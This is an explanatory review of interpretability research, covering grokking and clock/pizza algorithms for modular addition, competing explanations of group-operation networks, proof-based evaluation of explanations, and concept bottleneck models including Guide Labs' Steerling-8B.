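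Earle and colleagues, including Kumar, have since rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. These AI agents picked parents, published their favourites and rated each other's pictures, again without a target. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull the agents evolved was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but its parts were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull. This is only one skull, but it suggests that breeding can provide part of the benefit without human visitors.

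### Getting cleaner networks from gradient descent

Two projects in 2026 found that gradient descent can get closer to the evolved networks than the original experiment suggested.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the same images of a skull, butterfly and apple. When they kept the special wiring of an evolved network and retrained its other weights, some neurons became symmetric. They also pruned ordinary trained networks by repeatedly finding pairs of neurons in a layer with very similar activity, removing one of each pair, and retraining. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods didn't produce such patterns, even when they left about the same number of weights.

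The result was fragile. A skull network with 12 layers developed orderly neurons after pruning, but networks with 11 or 13 layers did not. Do and colleagues also scored the networks by asking an AI model to judge pictures before and after a weight change. These scores are weaker evidence than the neuron images because they are difficult to interpret. According to the main text, a weight is good if the object stays recognisable, but the printed prompt has the model judge whether the picture's meaning has changed.

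*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Lehman and Stanley from the original paper, changes the loss instead. The team first reproduced the disorganised butterfly with ordinary training. They then added a second network, which is trained to compress each neuron's picture into two numbers and redraw it from them. The drawing network does better if its neurons have regular patterns, because the redrawing errors are added to its loss as a penalty. The second network learns only from the quarter of pixels it redraws best, so that it doesn't simply adapt to irregular patterns.

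Some of the resulting butterfly networks had much more symmetric neurons, depending on the random starting weights, but these drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. So gradient descent with a different loss may find a readable solution that ordinary training misses, though the solution may be less accurate and take more computing to find.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regular structure helps a network learn. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the penalty, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new problems after 8,000 steps instead of 98,000.

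This comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the second network. A second network with fixed random weights also made learning two to three times faster in some versions, so any tight constraint might provide part of the benefit. Faster learning doesn't show that a person could understand the result.

### What about large models?

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for everything a language model does, not for one of its answers. They answer the objection that the networks are tiny by arguing that large models also behave as if they were fractured. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that how it added depended on the objects it was adding.

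GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it may have learned a single method or may have covered more cases while staying fractured. Their argument implies that correct answers can't show which happened. Mistakes can't either, since a network with one general method can still fail for other reasons.

Another objection is that each network saw only one picture. A network can get every pixel right without learning the picture's symmetry, so the training did little to encourage that learning. Someone who had to draw thousands of skulls would save effort by learning what they have in common. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a network, but think that fracture would remain wherever data is scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge.

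Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no orderly structure in it, even after pruning. But training on three unrelated pictures is a poor test of whether a network would learn what many similar pictures have in common.

Some researchers expect large models to be more orderly. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large, varied datasets converge on the same representations. Later work has disputed this hypothesis. Even if it is right, two networks can represent the same relationships between inputs but divide the work among their neurons differently. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) looks for symbolic structures that approximate the internal activity of networks, including language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,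 Cammarata reports that ordinary architectural improvements made image classifiers much easier to read.

By November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues considered the evidence on language models to be mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, days of the week and colours, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may be unified on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on the rest. Testing this would require a way to measure fracture in a model that has no evolved counterpart for comparison.

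## A small network that learned modular addition

Ordinary training sometimes produces a network that people can understand. The best-known example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 9 = 4 because 16 is 4 more than 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12.

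The network read two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and had to predict a + b modulo 113. It had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

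The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still got most of the unseen pairs wrong. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", a name from a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats each number as an angle. Its first step replaces a with two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each number is from the next. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

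```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
```

The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

```
score(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
         = cos(w(a + b − c))
```

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the score peaks where c equals a + b, ignoring complete turns.

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 is at 270. The first identity gives (−0.87 × 0) − (−0.5 × −1) = −0.5, and the second gives (−0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, which is the angle for 4. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, because 210 + 270 = 480, which is 120 degrees more than a full turn.

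| Possible answer | Its angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90° | 0.87 |
| 4 | 120° | 1.00 |
| 5 | 150° | 0.87 |
| 7 | 210° | 0.00 |
| 10 | 300° | −1.00 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answers score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores.

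### Testing the explanation

The score formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs across all pairs and all possible answers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with the formula's predictions, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the outputs that the formula left out had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

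Ablation gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

These tests could have failed, and they cover every input the network can receive. This is a lot of achieved transparency compared with the earlier cases, and readability did not reduce performance. However, it took a great deal of manual work on one very small network.

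Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see what the network had been doing during the long delay. At each stage of training, they measured how well it did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its test accuracy barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar did not grok at all. Most of the learning was therefore gradual, though it would have looked sudden from accuracy alone. But the researchers needed to know which frequencies the finished network used before they could make these measurements, and they could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

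### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training four times from different random weights and found the same algorithm each time, though it used three or four frequencies that varied from run to run. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of architecture might matter more than the starting weights. They called the algorithm above the "clock" and argued that similar networks often learn a different one, the "pizza".

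The clock has to multiply values for a by values for b, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks on addition modulo 59 with attention fixed so that every position in the input counted equally. Those networks could only add the points for a and b together, which amounts to finding the point halfway between them.

On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 9 add up to 4, and their halfway point is in the direction of 240 degrees. For 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, it is at 60 degrees, exactly opposite. Every pair with a sum of 4 has its halfway point on the line through the centre that joins these two directions, and each other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from which line the point is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

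The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The sums 5 + 11 = 4 and 1 + 7 = 8 have different answers, but both halfway points are at the centre. The pizza's score includes an extra factor for this:

```
pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The factor is 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks towards zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. When the modulus is odd, some pairs are nearly opposite, but none are exactly so. The network compensates for small factors by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another.

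Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network with fixed attention, keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output, and the clock formula about 75%. With ordinary attention, the network they examined looked like a clock. When they varied the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from one type to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock.

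A less famous result from the same experiments gives more reason to doubt that training reliably finds a readable solution. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly left for later work to explain. Many of these runs used weakened attention, so the percentages are weak evidence about standard transformers.

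### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks have more in common than the two names suggest. It compares their method to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose someone wants 7 + 9 on the 12-hour clock and knows that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 0 when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, the first condition allows 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows 0, 4 and 8, so the answer must be 4.

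A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the network can't use exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues think it uses approximate ones. Each frequency picks out a set of numbers near the right answer on that frequency's circle, and only one number clearly belongs to all of a handful of such sets. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fitted that prediction well. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact remainders.

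On this account, clocks and pizzas could be two ways of carrying out one plan, much as two programs can search a maze by the same strategy but store their data differently. Whether the networks learned "the same algorithm" then depends on how detailed the description is, and someone who wanted to edit the weights would need the more detailed one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the details match too. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock and examined its neurons' inputs before the ReLU. In a clock, these inputs should form points on the edge of a circle, but they filled a disc, as in a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded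 that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

If the newer account is right, the best-tested explanation in the field had one step wrong. The circles, the frequencies and the approximate formula for the output stay the same, but the middle step changes. In the original explanation, attention multiplied the waves for a and b. In the newer account, the first neurons receive a plain sum of the two waves, and the ReLU performs the rest of the step. Tests on the output could not have distinguished the two accounts, because both predict nearly the same output.

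*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training produces waves. It studies simpler networks without attention, mostly on addition modulo 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, each frequency grows at its own rate, and the one that starts largest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights soon outgrows the rest. Because this depends on the random starting weights, the frequencies differ between runs.

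Each neuron's contribution to the answer is unreliable by itself, but He and colleagues showed that most of the errors cancel when many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread starting points on the circle. If their account is right, the method depends only on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, so a trained network should still work if the ReLU is replaced with another function that has such a part. They tested this without retraining the network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4% with the cube, which has no such part.

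### The same networks, two explanations

Researchers disagreed more sharply over a related task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects have 120 reorderings, which gives 14,400 pairs.

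Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. Rotation is a special case, so this would extend the modular addition result to a family of tasks. Their formula explained 85% of the variation in the output, and ablations supported it. Across 50 runs, networks learned different sets of matrices and different numbers of sets. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share a general method, but that the parts each one learns are somewhat arbitrary.

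Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons represent simple facts about the result, such as whether object 5 ends up in first place. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, and together they identify the reordering. Stander and colleagues also supported their explanation with experiments on the network's parts. They wrote that it was extremely hard to be confident of a conclusion even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

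Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described only swap around a small set of vectors inside the network. This made it possible to combine the two accounts. Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter way to decide which explanation was better.

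### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross and colleagues use an explanation of a network to help prove that it is accurate. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding. A correct explanation should allow a shortcut. For example, someone who knows that a network treats thousands of inputs the same way can check them all at once.

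Wu and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Work out by how much the right answer beats the others in the idealised version.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.

If the winning margin is too big for the differences to overturn, the real network must also give the right answer. The program reports the share of inputs for which this holds. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step uses the real weights, but it does make the differences large and the guarantee weak. The method scores an explanation by how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy and how much faster the proof is than running the network on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

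Wu and colleagues used their explanation to construct proofs that ran three times faster than checking every pair. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee, even though both had passed the usual tests. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may not fit, or it may fit but the proof sets too low a bound on accuracy.

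The method's guarantees can be too cautious, which is a serious problem. Gross and colleagues developed it on one-layer transformers with no MLP, trained to find the largest of several numbers, and found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. But every real network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once. These worst cases compound as the calculation goes on, so a guarantee could become worthless in a larger network even if the explanation was good. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs.

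### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a deeper difficulty than the arguments over clocks and reorderings suggest. Those arguments might just reflect hard problems that took several attempts. The team trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false answer. The networks were small enough for the team to list and test every candidate explanation.

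In a single network, several different circuits reproduced the behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation either. Several algorithms matched the network's internal activity under intervention, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

Different algorithms can compute the same function. One way to check whether exactly one of two inputs is true is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods have different intermediate steps. If tests on a network support both, they don't show which steps the network takes.

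Tiny networks may be unusually bad in this respect, because an explanation of a very simple function has few ways to be wrong. The work on modular addition suggests that several correct explanations can also coexist at different levels. Any of them will do for someone who only wants to predict outputs. The choice matters more to someone who plans to change the network or needs to know what it will do on untested inputs, because the explanations could disagree in those cases. The practical response, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

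Another response is to put off choosing an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first saying what it is. It counts two explanations as equivalent if every network that could implement one could also implement the other. People disagreed over clocks and pizzas because of this kind of question, whether two networks share an explanation, but answering it would still leave the shared explanation to be worked out.

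### From small networks to language models

The circles also appear in other small networks, though they are sometimes hard to recognize. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime also grokked, but earlier analyses found a jumble of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from the analysis. Modulo 7, for example, every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the trained network looks as tidy as one that adds. A network that seems unreadable may therefore have a simple structure that people have looked for in the wrong way.

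*Assign and Add* (2026) trained a transformer on sums that sometimes had variables in place of numbers. The network looked up the variables' values, then added them with the same circuit it used for plain numbers. That circuit relied on waves like those in the older networks.

Language models are a harder test, since they learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices, which combine circles with a line that tracks the number's size. They conclude that the models add by rotating, using the clock algorithm. A model could add using the line alone, but preliminary results on GPT-J, one of the three, suggested that this would be much less accurate because positions along the line are noisy. Given how the clock explanation fared in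 small networks, the claim that the models use circles is probably safer than the claim about exactly how they combine them.

Nikankin and colleagues had described the same ability very differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For instance, one neuron raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and they classified it as responding both to results between 4 and 6 and to a pattern of digits. No single neuron does the sum, but many of them raise the score of the right answer.

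The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 repeats its response every ten numbers, like a wave with a period of ten. In He and colleagues' small networks, too, each neuron made an imperfect contribution, and the exact method appeared only when the contributions were added up. A circular algorithm may therefore look like a bag of heuristics to someone who examines one neuron at a time. But this doesn't explain the neurons that respond to a range of results, and a collection of heuristics may not cover every sum. The important disagreement is over whether the model will add correctly in cases unlike its training examples.

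Recent work suggests that the machinery for arithmetic is at least fairly general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that a compact set of neurons handles arithmetic whether the problem appears in symbols, computer code or words. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for both ordinary addition and questions such as which month comes six months after August. This counts against the worry, raised by GPT-3's trouble with chickens and ducks, that a model learns to add separately for each kind of object. The shared mechanism works in base 10, even for months and weekdays. A small network trained only on sums modulo 12 would be likely to learn a circle with 12 positions, but a language model that already adds in base 10 can reuse that mechanism.

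Whether training produces circles can depend on how the text is split into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When long numbers were split into tokens of three digits each, every token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned circles. When each number was a single token, several methods worked equally well, and whether a model learned circles depended on the optimiser, the version of gradient descent used to train it.

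## Models built around named concepts

Three teams in turn tried to explain how small networks combine reorderings of five objects. Some researchers would rather avoid this kind of analysis by deciding before training what the parts of a model will mean.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using models that people can understand directly in medicine, criminal justice and other areas where mistakes do serious harm. Rudin objected to training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, because then nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Mike Wu and colleagues' decision trees have this problem.

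A second model can also match the first one's outputs while using different inputs. Most models that predict whether someone will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race, and readers could wrongly conclude that the first model uses race too.

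Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, this short list of rules, which a learning algorithm found, was about as accurate:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:               predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences:   predict arrest
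else if more than 3 prior offences:            predict arrest
else:                                          predict no arrest
```

The COMPAS comparison doesn't show that a short list of rules can replace a trained neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if published.

Rudin argues more generally that a limited dataset usually leaves room for many different models that are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to understand, though Rudin accepts that finding it may be hard. The argument is most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. The individual pixels of a photograph don't mean anything, so someone has to build the meaningful quantities into the network.

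### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by splitting a network into two stages:

```
prediction = f(g(x))
```

The first stage of a concept bottleneck model turns an image into scores for a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The second stage makes the prediction from those scores alone. For one task, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. The second stage was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the concept scores. If the network mistook a black wing for a brown one, a birdwatcher could correct the wing-colour scores and see whether the predicted species changed.

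The other task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns separately to predict them.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, with a loss that adds the error on the final answer to the error on the concepts, multiplied by a chosen weight.

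| Training | X-ray error, on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Rudin's claim therefore held up on the x-rays but not quite on the birds. The networks learned the concepts, getting only about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the same attributes from a standard network's activity, the classifiers got about 9% wrong.

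Replacing two of the ten x-ray scores with the true values also reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In another experiment, each bird species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds in testing, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck networks, which had relied less on the background.

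### Scores that mean more than their names

These results depend on each score measuring only the concept it is named after. Suppose a network gives crows a score of 0.91 for "black wings" and ravens a score of 0.93. Both scores correctly mean "yes", so both would pass a test of concept accuracy. But the second stage could use the small difference between them to tell crows from ravens, and a person reading the name "black wings" would not know that the score was being used this way.

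A score named for one concept can also carry information about another. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. Someone could still calculate exactly how changing that score would affect the output, even though its label leaves out gender.

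Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the scores lowers the error on the final answer. Koh and colleagues saw a likely case when they trained an x-ray network with very little weight on the concepts. Giving this network the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse, presumably because the second stage relied on other information in the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this weight.

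The simplest way to prevent leakage is independent training. The second stage is trained only on true concept labels, so it cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the concept scores. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the independently trained networks also benefited most from corrections, but they misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training. It is hard to know how much of joint training's advantage came from leakage and how much from legitimate improvements to the scores.

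Another repair is to round every score to yes or no. This removes the decimal places but may not remove the code, since eight yes-or-no answers can give each of 256 species its own pattern, and the bird network has 112 answers. Researchers are still working on leakage, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites at least four papers on measuring or removing it, including one about bottlenecks with yes-or-no scores.

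The bird labels have a separate problem. The original annotations described individual photographs, but they were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) warns that this introduces artifacts. For example, a label may describe a wing that the photograph doesn't show. A network could also get every concept right by recognising the species and listing its usual attributes. The explanation would then be backwards, because the network would recognise a crow and infer from that that its wings are black. The x-ray labels don't have this problem, since two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

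Even a bottleneck without leakage explains only one layer. A doctor can see that the network detected a bone spur, but not how. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) describes a method meant to make every layer readable by training the network one layer at a time. After each round of training, a person looks at what the neurons respond to and picks out the meaningful ones. The method freezes those neurons and retrains the others, with a penalty for duplicating the accepted ones. This repeats until the person finds nothing new. The process takes a lot of human attention, and the only check on a neuron is that someone recognised a pattern in it.

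### Prototypes and concept whitening

Concept bottlenecks need people to label the concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues avoided this with "This looks like that", a prototype network that explains a prediction by comparing the image with training examples. In an example from Rudin, who worked on the project, the network learns to classify birds by picking out parts of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a particular blue jay. It then scores a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. According to Rudin, these models were about as accurate as the standard networks they were based on, though harder to train.

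The comparisons are part of the computation, so they avoid Rudin's main objection to explanations made afterwards. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, which need not agree with what people see as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that even JPEG compression, which people may barely notice, could disrupt the matching. A user who sees two similar heads side by side will probably assume that the network matched them for their colour or shape, when it may have used something else.

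Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, reorganises a layer instead of narrowing it. It first makes the layer's directions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. It then rotates the layer so that example images of a chosen concept, such as beds, strongly activate one particular axis. The remaining axes can carry other information, so the chosen concepts don't have to be sufficient for the task.

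Removing correlations makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². One axis can therefore contain information about another concept even after whitening.

### Concepts in a language model

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and nobody has a complete list of them. Early attempts mostly dealt with narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that works on classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label the concepts. The method also works for generating text. Madsen and colleagues thought concept lists made for particular classification tasks were much too narrow for training a general model.

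Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which released an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B in February 2026. In June the company gave invited users access to Clarity, a platform built on a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026) call Clarity a research preview in *Introducing Clarity*.

Steerling is a diffusion model, which means that it starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over several steps. For each token, a transformer produces a vector, as in other language models. A concept module then splits that vector into three parts, and each part contributes to the score of every possible token:

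```
token's score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder
```

The model has 33,732 named concepts. Each has its own direction, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. As a made-up example, if "contract law" has an activity of 0.8 and its direction adds 2.5 to the score of "court" at full strength, the concept adds 2.0 to that score. The model also has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times as many, which work the same way but are learned without labels.

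The remainder is what is left of the original vector after subtracting the two concept parts, so the three parts always add up to the original vector, even if the concepts are useless. Guide Labs can truthfully say that the accounting is exact, but this alone doesn't make the model understandable. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's output depended mostly on the remainder, the accounting would still be exact but would explain almost nothing.

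They therefore added three penalties to the usual loss. One trains the named concepts to match labels on the training text, another trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones leave out, and the third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. The third penalty only measures correlation, so it has the same weakness as whitening. To limit leakage, they also sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, which is a partial version of independent training.

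### Where the names came from

People could not label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work:

1. An AI model read 44 million short passages and described each with tags, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and the team discarded about 17,000 that were not coherent enough.
3. An AI model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates. With a few lists of tones and other categories, this gave the 33,732 concepts.
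4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

The labels apply to whole passages, but the concept module scores each token separately. During training, the model combines these scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For example, three tokens with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.6. The model can therefore satisfy a label by activating the concept on any one token, including the wrong one.

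The labels are also noisy. When the labelling model chose concepts for passages it had not trained on, an AI judge rated the concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. A rating of 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present.

Guide Labs tested with people whether the names made sense. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and nothing coherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from:

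| Source of the name | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' AI model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

This test is fair because the names could have failed it. But it tested whether the names fitted the labelled text, which existed before the language model, so it doesn't show whether Steerling uses its "contract law" direction for contract law. The closest check in the report compares the tokens that each direction promotes most with the concept's name. An AI judge rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average, so the names are often informative but far from perfect.

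### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measured the importance of the concept module by the size of each part's contribution to a token's score, ignoring its sign. On average, the concepts made up 87.6% of the total and the remainder 12.4%. The 87.6% includes named and unnamed concepts, so the share that a user can read by name must be smaller, and could be much smaller given how many concepts are unnamed.

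The measure can also overstate how much the concepts matter. Suppose that the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. By this measure, the concepts account for 10/11 of the score, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the remainder. This example isn't necessarily typical. A better test would be to switch off the remainder and see how much worse the model's predictions become.

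Guide Labs tried training smaller models without a remainder, so that all of the output had to pass through the concepts. Performance fell so much that the company kept the remainder in Steerling. This result is better evidence of how much a true bottleneck reduces performance than the company's headline comparisons are.

The unnamed concepts may become easier to understand later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that the company found after training, including one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. But finding them required interpreting an already trained model, which named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary. These interpretations need the same tests as the features that sparse autoencoders find in ordinary models.

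### The cost

In December 2025, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo announced in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the company had scaled up its method "without sacrificing performance". The later technical report makes the more cautious claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

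That comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training. Some of Steerling's problems had nothing to do with concepts. Late in the main training run, for example, Guide Labs hid too many tokens at once, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

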